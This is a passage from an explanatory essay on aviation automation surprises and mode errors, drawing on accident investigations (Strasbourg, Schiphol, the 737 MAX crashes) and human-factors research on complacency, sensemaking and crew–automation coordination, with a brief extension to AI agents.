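The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's poor monitoring of the airspeed, and their delay in going around. One contributing factor was the complexity of the automation, which the NTSB found was "inadequately described in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's pilot training". The others were the crew's nonstandard communication about the automation, the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches, the instructor's inadequate supervision, and fatigue.

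Other pilots had misunderstood the same feature without crashing. According to AIN, one Asiana instructor knew of at least three cases, and other airlines told safety board member Robert Sumwalt that pilots did not understand hold mode well. An investigator replied that Boeing had used the same logic on all its widebody aircraft since the early 1980s. That long record suggests that the feature seldom causes an accident by itself. It also means that pilots could misunderstand the feature for decades, because few flights would reveal the mistake.

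### Why most gaps end harmlessly

According to Woods and Sarter, going-sour accidents are rare because pilots' expertise usually stops the sequence and because a gap becomes dangerous only when it coincides with several other problems.

Much of this expertise is knowing how to avoid trouble with the automation. Pilots told Woods and Sarter that they warned each other about features that could "burn" them. Some airlines restricted the use of particular modes, and training managers thought the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. A poorly designed feature may cause few accidents because pilots have learned to work around it, so a low accident rate is weak evidence that the design is good.

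A few weeks before the accident at Strasbourg, the captain had stopped another dangerous descent. On 4 December 1991, he was levelling off in an A320 in open descent mode when its descent rate increased to 5,000 feet a minute. He overrode the autopilot and levelled the aircraft himself. Air Inter and Airbus never found the cause, though they suggested a change in the wind or his use of the airbrakes. The event troubled him, and on the flight to Lyon before the accident he invited another A320 captain to the cockpit to discuss it. He therefore knew that an A320 could descend much faster than its crew wanted, and he had acted correctly when it did, but on the approach to Strasbourg he was busy with the turn.

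The British Airways crew who made a similar mistake on approach received a ground proximity warning and abandoned the landing. Air Inter's A320s had no ground proximity warning system. According to the FAA's summary, France did not require one, partly because trials in the 1970s had produced many false alarms. Air Inter had taken part in those trials. By the time of the accident, it had started buying the equipment for its A320s but had not installed any.

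Reports from US crews suggest how much a ground proximity warning could matter. Between January 1983 and April 1991, NASA's reporting system received 64 reports from crews who had had one, and in at least 35 of these the crew said it had prevented an accident. The crews reported voluntarily and could not know what would have happened without the warning. It is also uncertain whether a warning would have saved the Strasbourg aircraft, since the crew would have had to react immediately. The Commission says only that they lost a last opportunity.

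Inexperience on the aircraft also contributed at Strasbourg and San Francisco. The Strasbourg report cites research by the psychologist René Amalberti, who estimated that pilots need about 800 hours on a new-generation aircraft to form a clear idea of what they do and do not know about it. Investigators also plotted accidents from the records of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, by the pilot's hours on the type. Most fell between 100 and 700 hours, with a peak at about 250.

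The ICAO figures include accidents in which the automation played no part. They also do not show how many pilots were flying at each level of experience. If many pilots had around 250 hours on their aircraft, that group would have more accidents even if each flight was equally safe. The peak is consistent with new pilots being more vulnerable, but it does not measure how much more.

The factors that contributed to the Strasbourg accident were connected, because one late change of plan made the error both more likely and harder to catch. The change led to an unfamiliar type of approach and to the controller's headings. The headings gave the captain a reason to stay in heading mode, and the tight turn drew both pilots' attention away from the descent.

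Woods and Sarter call a related pattern the escalation principle. When a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster, the crew has to monitor, communicate and decide more. Automation that is awkward to use adds work at the same time. At Nagoya, the first officer had to fly the aircraft, correct its path and change the mode within a few seconds, and the captain's instructions added to his tasks. A crew with several minutes could have handled these tasks one at a time.

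### How often it happens

From reported incidents, the Strasbourg investigators roughly estimated that A320 crews confused the angle of descent with the rate of descent, and failed to notice for some time, about once in every 100,000 flying hours. The world's A320s had flown more than a million hours by the end of 1992, which implies at least ten such errors. At most one of these errors, at Strasbourg, had destroyed an aircraft.

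This figure is based on a small number of incidents that crews chose to report. If many others went unreported, the error was more common than the estimate suggests, and an even smaller share of cases ended in an accident. Instructors saw the error fairly often in training, where pilots usually noticed and corrected it quickly. The estimate covers only errors that lasted long enough to be dangerous.

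A joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry later examined automation problems on a wider range of aircraft. Its members included Sarter, Woods, and people from Airbus, Boeing, airlines and pilots' unions. The group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on accident and major incident investigations, pilots' reports to NASA, and records made by cockpit observers on routine flights. It classifies errors in selecting modes separately from errors in programming the flight management system.

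Accident investigations can show how often a mode error was present when a flight went badly wrong, but not how often pilots made the same error and landed safely. Reports to NASA include many of the safe landings, but only those that pilots chose to report. Observers on routine flights can also record errors that caused no harm, and their records are the best source for estimating how often a crew recovers. However, pilots may be more careful when watched, and an observer can miss a gap that the pilots have missed too.

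The working group noted that the accident rate in commercial aviation was the lowest it had ever been, and that improved automation had contributed significantly. Woods and Sarter had worried in 1998 that going-sour accidents made up a significant part of the remaining risk, and said that only future events would show whether that part was growing. It could grow even while such accidents became rarer, if other kinds of accident declined faster, so an increase in the share of accidents that involve automation would not by itself show that flying with it had become more dangerous.

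## What happens when the automation itself misjudges the situation?

At Strasbourg, Nagoya and San Francisco, the automation had accurate data about the aircraft, while the crews held mistaken beliefs. But the sensor readings, stored data and rules that automation relies on can also misrepresent the situation. For example, an autothrottle that receives a false height may cut the thrust for landing while the aircraft is still 2,000 feet up, and the crew then has to detect an error that none of them made.

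### Literal-minded automation

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (not the psychologist Earl Wiener, who surveyed the 757 pilots) warned of this danger in 1950. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, takes from him the idea of a literal-minded machine, one that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. It acts correctly for the situation its model describes, and may do harm when the real situation is different. An autothrottle's model may consist of only a height, a flap setting and a rule about what to do when both have certain values.

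Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker applied this idea to aviation accidents in 2024. They call the dangerous kind of automation "wrong, strong and silent".

Automation is "wrong" here when its action fits the data but not the actual situation. Software can meet its specification exactly and still be wrong, because the specification defines how to respond to a reading, and the reading may be false.

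"Strong" refers to authority, or how much the automation may control. Pilots grant some of this authority when they engage a mode, and designers grant the rest in advance. For example, a stall-protection system may be able to lower the nose even if the crew hasn't engaged anything.

"Silent" automation has low observability, meaning the crew cannot easily tell what it is doing or will do next. It may be silent in this sense even while an alarm is sounding, if the alarm doesn't help the crew identify which system is acting.

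Dekker and Woods often add that such automation is hard to direct. A crew may recognise that the automation is doing the wrong thing but have no quick way to correct it except to switch it off and fly by hand, which is itself hard on some systems.

The combination of these properties matters more than any one of them. Suppose the autothrottle cut the thrust at 2,000 feet and the display showed the reason, which was a measured height below 27 feet. The automation would still be wrong and strong, but a pilot who read the display would know to disconnect the autothrottle.

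Like automation, a pilot may trust a false airspeed reading and lower the nose to escape a stall that isn't happening. But a pilot can doubt an instrument, compare it with others, or look out of the window. Software can make such comparisons only if its designers provided for them. Dekker and Woods argue that designers will never anticipate every mismatch, so somebody has to be able to notice when the automation is wrong and redirect it.

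### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with 135 people on board. The first officer was flying while the captain instructed him as part of his training on the airline's routes, and a third pilot sat behind them as a safeguard. The Dutch Safety Board published its report on the accident in 2010.

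The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. The left one was faulty and gave a height of minus 8 feet as the aircraft approached at about 2,000 feet. The autothrottle took its height from this altimeter, while the autopilot in use relied on the right one, which was working correctly.

Just before touchdown, the autothrottle on this aircraft normally closes the throttles in a mode called retard flare, which engages below 27 feet if the flaps are out far enough and certain other conditions are met. The flaps were already out, so the false height triggered the mode. The autothrottle reduced both engines to idle, and the main flight displays showed "RETARD".

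Idle thrust looked normal at that moment. The controller had turned the aircraft towards the runway at a short distance from it, so the aircraft was still above the glideslope when it reached the localizer. The crew had to descend more steeply to reach the glideslope, and the autothrottle would normally reduce thrust in a steep descent. The 737 also displays "RETARD" in some ordinary descents.

The difference became important once the aircraft was on the glideslope. The autothrottle would have added thrust in its speed-holding mode as the aircraft slowed to the selected speed of 144 knots, but in retard flare mode it kept the engines at idle. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose further to keep the aircraft on the glideslope.

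The speed dropped below 144 knots at about 750 feet. The crew was still working through the landing checklist, and nobody reacted until the stall warning shook the control columns at 460 feet. At a normal rate of descent, the falling speed was visible on the displays for about 25 seconds before the warning.

The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over at the same time, which seems to have interrupted him. The autothrottle was still engaged and pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds after the warning began, the captain applied full thrust, but the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover. It hit a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, and nine people died, including all three pilots.

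The pilots had some evidence of the original fault. The false height appeared on the captain's display, and it had set off landing gear warnings earlier in the descent, which the captain linked to the radio altimeter. To foresee the danger, he would also have needed to know that the left altimeter supplied height readings to the autothrottle even when the crew was using the right autopilot. Pilots' manuals did not explain this.

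The pilots could still have saved the aircraft without understanding the cause. The Safety Board found that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because it was not stable. A pilot who watched the airspeed could have added thrust by hand and disconnected the autothrottle. The same fault had occurred on two of the aircraft's previous eight landings, and those crews landed safely. As with the going-sour accidents, the false reading became fatal only in combination with the late turn, the steep descent that hid the idle thrust, and the unfinished checklist.

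### The 737 MAX accidents

The crew at Schiphol had engaged the autothrottle. In the two 737 MAX accidents, however, the pilots were flying by hand when a function they had not engaged moved the tail surface in opposition to their control inputs.

Boeing had added this function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to the MAX because its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when the nose was high. MCAS worked from the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle was too large while the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down, for up to about ten seconds at a time. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them.

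The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. It could therefore act on a false reading without checking it against the other sensor.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's stall warning began as the aircraft left the ground, and alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer. The first officer's trim inputs were shorter, and the stabiliser moved further and further nose-down until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

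According to the report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed towards the cause, but it did not work on about 80% of the MAX fleet, including this aircraft. Boeing knew this before the accident and had not told the US aviation regulator.

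The pilots could see and hear the trim wheels turning beside them, so they could have known that something was moving the stabiliser. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser told pilots to cut the electrical power to the trim. But pilots associated a runaway with continuous movement, and this movement stopped whenever the captain trimmed. An older system on the 737 also routinely turns the trim wheels in manual flight, so their movement was not in itself alarming.

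Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the trim and flew on to Jakarta, so a crew could recover without knowing about MCAS. However, their log entries did not mention the stall warning or how they had stopped the stabiliser, so the next crew had to work out the problem for themselves.

After this accident, Boeing and the US regulator told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if the same thing happened. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had more information when, on 10 March 2019, their left sensor failed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS lowered the nose twice, and the pilots cut the power to the trim.

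This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser tilted too far nose-down. With the power off, the pilots could move it only by turning the trim wheel by hand. The engines were still near takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail prevented the pilots from turning the wheel. They seem to have switched the power back on to use the electric trim, which also allowed MCAS to act again. MCAS lowered the nose further, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

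The Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to MCAS. The NTSB, which took part in the investigation, agreed that MCAS had started the sequence, but thought the crew could have recovered by controlling the airspeed and using the electric trim fully before switching it off. Both views are consistent with the recorded events. But even though the crew knew that MCAS existed, the recovery the NTSB described was difficult, because it required them to do several things correctly and in the right order while a false stall warning was sounding.

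### How this differs from a wrong input

A pilot at Strasbourg could have found the cause by checking the rate of descent he had set, but that kind of check would not have helped in these accidents.

| | Strasbourg | Schiphol | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew had instructed | A much steeper descent than they intended | The correct speed for the approach | Nothing, because they were flying by hand |
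| What the automation's data showed | The aircraft's actual state | A height of minus 8 feet | A dangerously high angle of attack |
| What the automation did | Flew the descent the crew had set | Closed the throttles for landing | Moved the stabiliser nose-down |
| Signs of the cause in the cockpit | The letters on the panel that identified the mode | A false height and the annunciation "RETARD" | Moving trim wheels and conflicting instruments, but no sign that named MCAS |

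In the Schiphol and MAX accidents, the automation's data did not match the aircraft's situation, and the crew's understanding did not match what the automation was doing. A crew can correct its understanding without correcting the data. At Schiphol, the pilots did not need to fix the altimeter if they could tell that the autothrottle was no longer holding the speed.

A pilot diagnosing such a problem has to know which instrument is wrong and which functions use its reading. On the MAX, one bad sensor set off the stall warning, made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings unreliable and activated MCAS. The crew could reasonably have treated these symptoms as separate problems.

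Mumaw's *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) lists what a crew should be able to learn from its displays, including the automation's state and targets, whether it is near the limit of what it can do, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. The display at Schiphol showed the mode but did not warn that the height data were false. The MAX did not show the crew which function was active or warn them about its data. Mumaw's title also raises the question of whether to call such events automation failures, since the software in each case did what its designers had specified.

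The obvious technical remedy for these particular accidents is to compare sensors. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing also limited how often MCAS can activate and how far it can move the stabiliser. Comparing the radio altimeters could similarly have kept the autothrottle at Schiphol out of retard flare mode.

Dekker and Woods accept that better sensor design would have helped, but they object to treating each accident as a separate design flaw with its own repair. Automation can misjudge a situation because of bad sensor data, but also because its software has hidden dependencies or meets conditions that its designers did not consider. Dekker and Woods want designers to assume that powerful automation will sometimes misbehave, and to analyse and test how people will detect this and take over.

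This is a reasonable inference from a varied set of accidents, but they do not show how large the remaining risk is. Comparing sensors removes enough of a known danger to be worth doing in every such system. But when two sensors disagree, comparing them does not establish which one is right, so the function that depends on them has to switch off, and the pilots must then know that they have lost it.

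### Eighteen incidents and accidents

In *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to look for patterns across them. They used process tracing, which reconstructs an event step by step from its records. Accident investigators often organise such a reconstruction around what the crew did, but Rayo and colleagues followed the automated systems. They examined how mismatches between the crew, the machines and the actual situation developed and were resolved.

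Woods summarises the results in six findings. Several concern how automated systems affect each other, which is easy to miss in an analysis of one pilot and one machine.

One system can hide another's error. In the Schiphol accident, the autopilot kept the aircraft on the glideslope, which concealed the lack of thrust. The autopilot on China Airlines flight 006 had silently compensated for a failed engine in the same way. At Schiphol, the compensation also made recovery harder. By the time the stall warning sounded, the aircraft was slow, with its nose high and little height left.

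Connections between systems can also spread a fault and make a backup ineffective. An aircraft may carry two sensors so it can tolerate losing one. If an important function uses only one of them, the second sensor gives that function no protection. Rayo and colleagues found that the complexity of the automation could hide such connections, so that equipment that looked redundant behaved like a single point of failure.

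Systems meant to protect against failures can also fail. A missing alert delays the crew's diagnosis, and a false one may prompt the wrong action. Too many alerts at once can keep the crew from noticing the important one. On Lion Air flight 610, the stall warning was false and continuous, while the alert that could have identified the faulty sensor never appeared.

Other findings concern the automation's configuration, meaning which systems are engaged, in which modes, and what each controls. The displays could hide a configuration change or show it poorly, as with the indirect mode changes that Sarter and Woods had studied. Crews could also be unsure who or what had authority over a function. At Schiphol, for instance, the first officer moved the thrust levers by hand while the autothrottle was still engaged, and the autothrottle moved them back. When crews had trouble changing the configuration,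 control could return to them late and abruptly.

The misbehaviour sometimes began in a busy phase of flight, when the crew had less time than they expected to diagnose it, and it could also make events unfold faster. A crew may therefore know how to disconnect each system but not have time to work out which one to disconnect.

These findings extend the earlier account of automation surprises. The 737-300 studies were about whether a pilot understood a mode, but on a more automated aircraft, the pilot may have to understand how several systems, each working from different data, combine to produce the aircraft's behaviour. Woods describes this as people monitoring automation that monitors automation.

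Like other accident records, the eighteen selected events can show how a pattern develops, but not how common it is across all flights or how often automation prevented trouble. Woods's summary does not give the number of cases behind each finding, so readers cannot tell whether a pattern comes from two accidents or fifteen. The study's title mentions automation that helped, but all six findings are about how it hindered.

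The study is also not an independent test of Dekker and Woods's argument, because Rayo and Woods both work at Ohio State University and share an approach to studying people and machines. Researchers with a different approach might sort the eighteen cases into other patterns.

### Crew responses to system failures, 2000 to 2024

In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Perez Gago (2025) analysed final investigation reports from around the world on airliner system failures between 2000 and 2024, and judged whether each crew had responded appropriately. Perez Gago and Hansman (2026) reissued the work as a research report, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*.

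Some results are encouraging. Crews of newer-generation aircraft responded appropriately in a higher percentage of cases. Responses to hydraulic and electrical system failures were also better than in an earlier study that covered 1990 to 2000.

In both periods, crews responded poorly when the instruments, navigation systems or autoflight system (the autopilot, autothrottle and related equipment) failed. In the newer reports, they also responded poorly to fuel system failures.

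Alert messages may explain part of the difference. Modern aircraft have a crew alerting system, which displays a text message when it detects a failure. Crews responded better to hydraulic and electrical failures when such a message was their first sign of trouble. Their responses were not substantially different for failures involving instruments and navigation, fuel or autoflight.

Perez Gago interprets this using the engineer Mica Endsley's theory, which divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. If a hydraulic pump fails, a message naming the pump gives the crew much of the information they need. A message naming a faulty altimeter would help the crew perceive the fault, but they would still have to work out that the autothrottle uses this altimeter and may therefore close the throttles. The reports from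 2000 to 2024 contained many such difficulties, particularly when several things failed together or one system depended on another in a way the crew did not expect.

This agrees with Rayo and colleagues about the importance of hidden connections. The agreement is useful because the review covered all kinds of system failure, including those that had little to do with automation. The review also shows that new technology has not made every failure harder to handle, although a collection of automation accidents might give that impression. New technology seems to have helped most where the failed system was simple and an accurate message was nearly enough.

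The comparison still has weaknesses. If some kinds of failure lead to a full report only when the crew handles them badly, the percentage of appropriate responses to those failures will look too low. The better results on newer aircraft are also only a correlation, since those aircraft may have had different failures or better-trained crews.

### Woods's extension to AI agents

In his December 2025 talk, Woods argues that the same problems will occur with AI agents, software that can carry out tasks on its own. As agents become more capable, people give them more authority, so their mistakes have larger consequences. An agent's model of the world may be wrong, and people may also misunderstand what the agent is doing.

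Woods adds that agents will work in networks with people and other software, and that much of the difficulty is in coordinating them. His example is the outage at Amazon's cloud computing service on 20 October 2025, when a breakdown in one part of the infrastructure interrupted many services that seemed unrelated to it. He wants designers to test how well people and agents coordinate when something disrupts their work, and proposes diagrams that show what the software will do next.

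The talk presents this as an argument by analogy. Its most detailed evidence is the eighteen aviation cases. The cloud outage shows how failures spread through connected software, but not how an AI agent might misjudge its situation. Pilots have years of training and a limited set of modes to learn, whereas an AI agent may have no fixed list of modes. That could make the gap harder to close than in a cockpit, but the aviation cases do not show how much harder.

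## Does the fault lie with the pilot, the design or the coordination between them?

People can agree on what happened in an accident but disagree about what was at fault. At Schiphol, for example, both the false height reading and the crew's late reaction contributed. An airline that blames the pilots will change its training, while a manufacturer that accepts a design fault will change the aircraft. Researchers and manufacturers have offered four main explanations: the crew misused working equipment, the crew trusted the automation too much, designers automated too much, or the crew and the automation failed to coordinate.

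### Misuse of a working aircraft

When Woods and Sarter showed designers evidence of trouble between crews and automation, the designers often answered that the system had "performed as designed". Woods and Sarter quote an Airbus speaker, C. La Burthe, who argued along these lines at a safety conference in Washington in January 1997. La Burthe said that "clear misuse of automation" had contributed to crashes of "trouble free aircraft".

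The Strasbourg accident gives this argument some support. As far as investigators could tell, the A320 flew the descent the captain had set, and the crew might have prevented the accident by changing modes when the airline's procedure required it or by checking the minimum altitude. Other crews had flown the same type safely for hundreds of thousands of hours, so it was reasonable, before calling for a new control panel, to ask why this crew had not followed the procedures. Designers also told Woods and Sarter that cost, regulations, customers' requests and compatibility with earlier aircraft limited what designers could do. Woods and Sarter accept that some of these pressures are real.

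Equipment can work as designed and still lead to mistakes. *Perspectives on Human Error* gives an example from 1947, when investigations of military aviation accidents blamed pilot error. That conclusion seemed obvious because other pilots had flown the same aircraft successfully, the necessary data had been available, and the pilot was the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied pilots' errors, including 460 in operating the controls, and traced many of them to systematic features of the cockpit. If a control regularly leads competent pilots into error, retraining or dismissing one of them won't keep the next pilot from making the same mistake.

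Accident statistics do not settle whether the pilot or the design is at fault, because the same accident can have both kinds of cause. Woods and Sarter cite analyses in which human performance contributed to about 70 or 75% of aviation mishaps, but design may have contributed to more than the remaining 25 or 30%.

### Too much trust

Another explanation is complacency, the tendency to monitor automation too little because it is usually right. A related problem is automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information and thinking it through themselves. They may miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or do something wrong because the aid recommended it.

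In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley define "misuse" as this kind of over-reliance, which seems to be a narrower meaning than La Burthe's. A pilot can dial in the wrong number without relying too much on the automation.

The best evidence for complacency comes from laboratory experiments. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored for engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the volunteers were supposed to catch it. They caught far fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

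*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed such experiments and combined complacency and automation bias into a single model. In this model, a person with several tasks gives less attention to an automated system that seldom fails. Nothing bad happens, so they learn that it seems safe to check it even less. Eventually the system fails while their attention is elsewhere. But a single failure they notice may reduce their trust considerably.

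Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice did not remove it. Calling pilots complacent is therefore less of a criticism than it may sound. If most people monitor a reliable system less when they are busy, designers should expect pilots to do so too.

The main difficulty is deciding how much monitoring is enough. A pilot who spends more time on a display that is almost always right has less time for traffic, weather and airspeed. An observer therefore can't call a pilot complacent without a standard for how the pilot should divide their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey assume in their model that such a standard exists, but it would be hard to work one out for a busy approach.

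### Too much automation

One worry about over-automation is that pilots lose flying skills. In a pilot survey reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, 33% of the 105 responses to a question about automation described the loss of traditional flying skills as a significant issue in daily flying. One pilot wrote that flying less by hand made them more dependent on the automation. A pilot who then has to take over suddenly may be out of practice.

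Each additional function also gives pilots more to learn. Woods and Sarter describe how manufacturers add modes and options to make local improvements or satisfy different customers. Together these additions make the system complicated, though nobody decided it should be, and pilots have to manage that complexity. A simpler aircraft would have fewer modes for a crew to confuse.

Hancock (2014) objects more broadly in *Automation* that people mostly ask whether they can automate something when they should ask whether they ought to. He suggests that unlimited automation would eventually damage the quality of human life, so some tasks and pastimes should perhaps be exempt. That could be a good reason to leave a task to people even if a machine would do it more safely, but it doesn't explain why crews misunderstand automation.

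Over-automation has weaknesses as an explanation of accidents. Automation also prevents accidents, and the industry's safety record improved as aircraft became more automated. Switching the automation off is not always safer. Research for the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, describes incidents in which crews disconnected the autopilot after the aircraft flew too fast in turbulence, then strayed from their assigned altitude. The researchers thought that pilots who understood the automation better could probably have avoided flying by hand. "Too much automation" is also vague unless it is defined in advance as too many modes, too much authority or too little practice at flying by hand.

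### A failure of coordination

Norman agreed that automation was causing trouble but denied that there was too much of it. In his view, its level of intelligence was awkwardly intermediate. It could do much of a pilot's work, but it could not handle every abnormal situation and did not continually report what was happening, as a human colleague would. He thought designers could improve matters by making it either simpler or more capable.

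Woods and Sarter similarly reject the choice between human error and over-automation. They treat the pilot and the machine as a team whose members can each do what they normally do and still fail together, whereas both of those diagnoses treat them as separate components, one of which must have failed.

A mode error requires both a pilot who is confused about the mode and a machine that has more than one, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. Woods and Sarter apply the same reasoning to accidents, which they say have several contributors, all of them necessary and only together sufficient to cause the accident. They warn that blaming designers or managers instead of pilots would be no improvement.

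Woods and Sarter also noticed that each part of the industry tended to look to another part for solutions. Trainers wanted designers to build systems that pilots could learn in the time available, while designers wanted better training or changes in air traffic control to suit their automation. Each proposal could help, but Woods and Sarter thought the larger problem was that these groups worked mostly separately, even though automation had made their decisions depend more on one another.

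### Do the terms explain anything?

Suppose an investigator writes that a crew missed a mode change because they were complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed change, the investigator has renamed the event without explaining it. The same can happen with "loss of situation awareness", which may mean only that the crew did not know something that later proved important.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make three charges against such terms, using complacency as their main example:

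- They replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure.
- No observation could prove them wrong.
- People apply them to situations that they were never meant to describe.

Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people observably do. An investigator following this advice might report when each pilot last looked at the annunciations and what else they were doing, but not whether they were complacent.

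Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in a 2008 reply. They argued that researchers could measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and that these measures helped to predict performance. They also distinguished the concepts from performance. For example, an experimenter can stop a simulator and ask the pilot which mode is active, but the pilot may answer correctly and still fly badly, or answer wrongly and land without trouble.

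The reply works well for experiments. The 1993 experiment varied the pattern of the automation's failures and measured how many the volunteers caught, so the result could have contradicted the theory. The reply is a weaker defence of using these terms in accident reports, because an investigator usually cannot measure a crew's trust or awareness separately from what happened. The objection also matters outside research, because courts and inquests have accused practitioners of losing situation awareness.

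*Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to a later article by Dekker, keeps the term but argues that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. At Nagoya, for instance, the first officer could feel the force on the control wheel and the captain knew the mode, but nobody had connected the two. This view avoids locating the failure in one pilot's mind, but an investigator would still need to show which information failed to reach whom.

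### Hindsight bias

Anyone who judges an accident already knows how it ended. This makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict and several possible outcomes. He told some of them that one of these outcomes had happened, and they judged it more likely than people he had told nothing did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

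Woods and Sarter list questions that reviewers ask after an accident, such as how the crew could have missed the critical piece of information. In hindsight, the vertical speed display was obviously critical in the Strasbourg accident, but beforehand it was one of many things that needed the pilots' attention.

One way to reduce the bias is to put other pilots in the same situation without telling them what will happen. In the 737-300 study, 16 of the 20 pilots omitted a step from an aborted takeoff, which gave Sarter and Woods good reason to look for causes beyond the individual pilot. If only one had omitted it, a problem with that pilot's knowledge would have been a more plausible explanation.

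Even allowing for hindsight bias, a crew may have acted unreasonably. Ignoring a clear warning or skipping a required check can be a poor decision even if nothing bad follows. The bias can also lead people to judge designers too harshly, since a confusing button looks much more dangerous after a crash than it did to designers making hundreds of other decisions.

### A survey that compared two models

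In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker (2017) tried to test the complacency explanation against a rival, using answers from de Boer and Hurts's survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The pilots had a median age of 38 and a median of 7,500 flying hours, and slightly more than half were captains. The researchers recruited them through their union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings, and asked them to describe their most recent automation surprise, which 180 did.

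The rival was a sensemaking model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, in which people interpret what they see through a frame, their current understanding of the situation. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is about to descend may explain away small signs that it is not. A surprise occurs when the mismatch becomes too large to explain away, and the pilot then has to adjust the frame or find another. De Boer and Dekker derived three contrasting predictions from the two models.

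| Question | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce their trust? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% said it had not changed, and 9% rated the reduction at 4 or more on a six-point scale |
| How did they discover it? | Through an alert or a colleague | By themselves | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% through an alert and 5% through a colleague |
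| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor situation awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation in that situation | A system malfunction was one of the causes in 63% of the events |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking model fits on all three points. The answers about trust are the clearest evidence against the complacency model, but even they are not decisive. Parasuraman and Manzey say only that one failure may reduce trust considerably, and a pilot who realises that they entered the wrong number has no reason to trust the automation less. The statistical tests show that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, but they don't show that one model predicted the answers better.

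The question about discovery separates the models even less well, because a complacent pilot may also notice the problem without help once the aircraft starts to behave strangely. The survey could not include gaps that nobody noticed, and pilots may remember the problems they caught themselves better than those somebody else pointed out.

The answers about causes need the most interpretation. De Boer and Dekker count the reported malfunctions as evidence that pilots did not understand the automation, because certified aircraft equipment seldom fails. That is plausible, but some pilots may have been right about a fault, and we cannot know how many without checking individual events.

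Pilots could name several causes for each event, so the 180 events produced 315 answers. De Boer and Dekker report 24% for a wrong manual input and 19% for a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems, compared with 12% for too much trust or complacency and 8% for poor situation awareness. But the last two figures are shares of the 315 answers, while the 63% for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events. As shares of events, too much trust rises to 21% and poor situation awareness to 14%. The 19% for lack of knowledge is probably already a share of events, in which case pilots mentioned too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

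The researchers also asked how often each factor was involved in surprises generally. On a scale from one to six, lack of knowledge averaged 3.1, too much trust 2.9 and poor situation awareness 2.6. This order favours the sensemaking model, but the differences are small.

The survey is more useful for showing how common and serious surprises are. De Boer and Dekker estimate from the frequency and severity pilots reported that, about once every three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. Only one pilot described a surprise that had damaged the aircraft.

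The two models may also describe different events. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* argues that surprises arise in different ways and need different remedies. It identifies inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state as the two main causes. A pilot might therefore be surprised on one flight because they did not know a rule, and on another because they knew the rule but were not watching the automation.

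### What counts as an automation failure?

In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson, who study operators in nuclear power plant simulators, started a debate in a human factors journal about the term "automation failure". They thought that experiments relied too heavily on automation that suddenly stopped working. Operators in real accidents had faced more complicated problems. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore proposed three kinds of automation-induced difficulty:

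- In an elementary failure, a function stops working or gives degraded output, perhaps because of a hardware or programming fault.
- In a systemic failure, the parts may work as intended but the automation meets conditions outside those it was designed for, or acts on a faulty sensor.
- In an interaction breakdown, the automation has hidden modes or gives operators misleading support.

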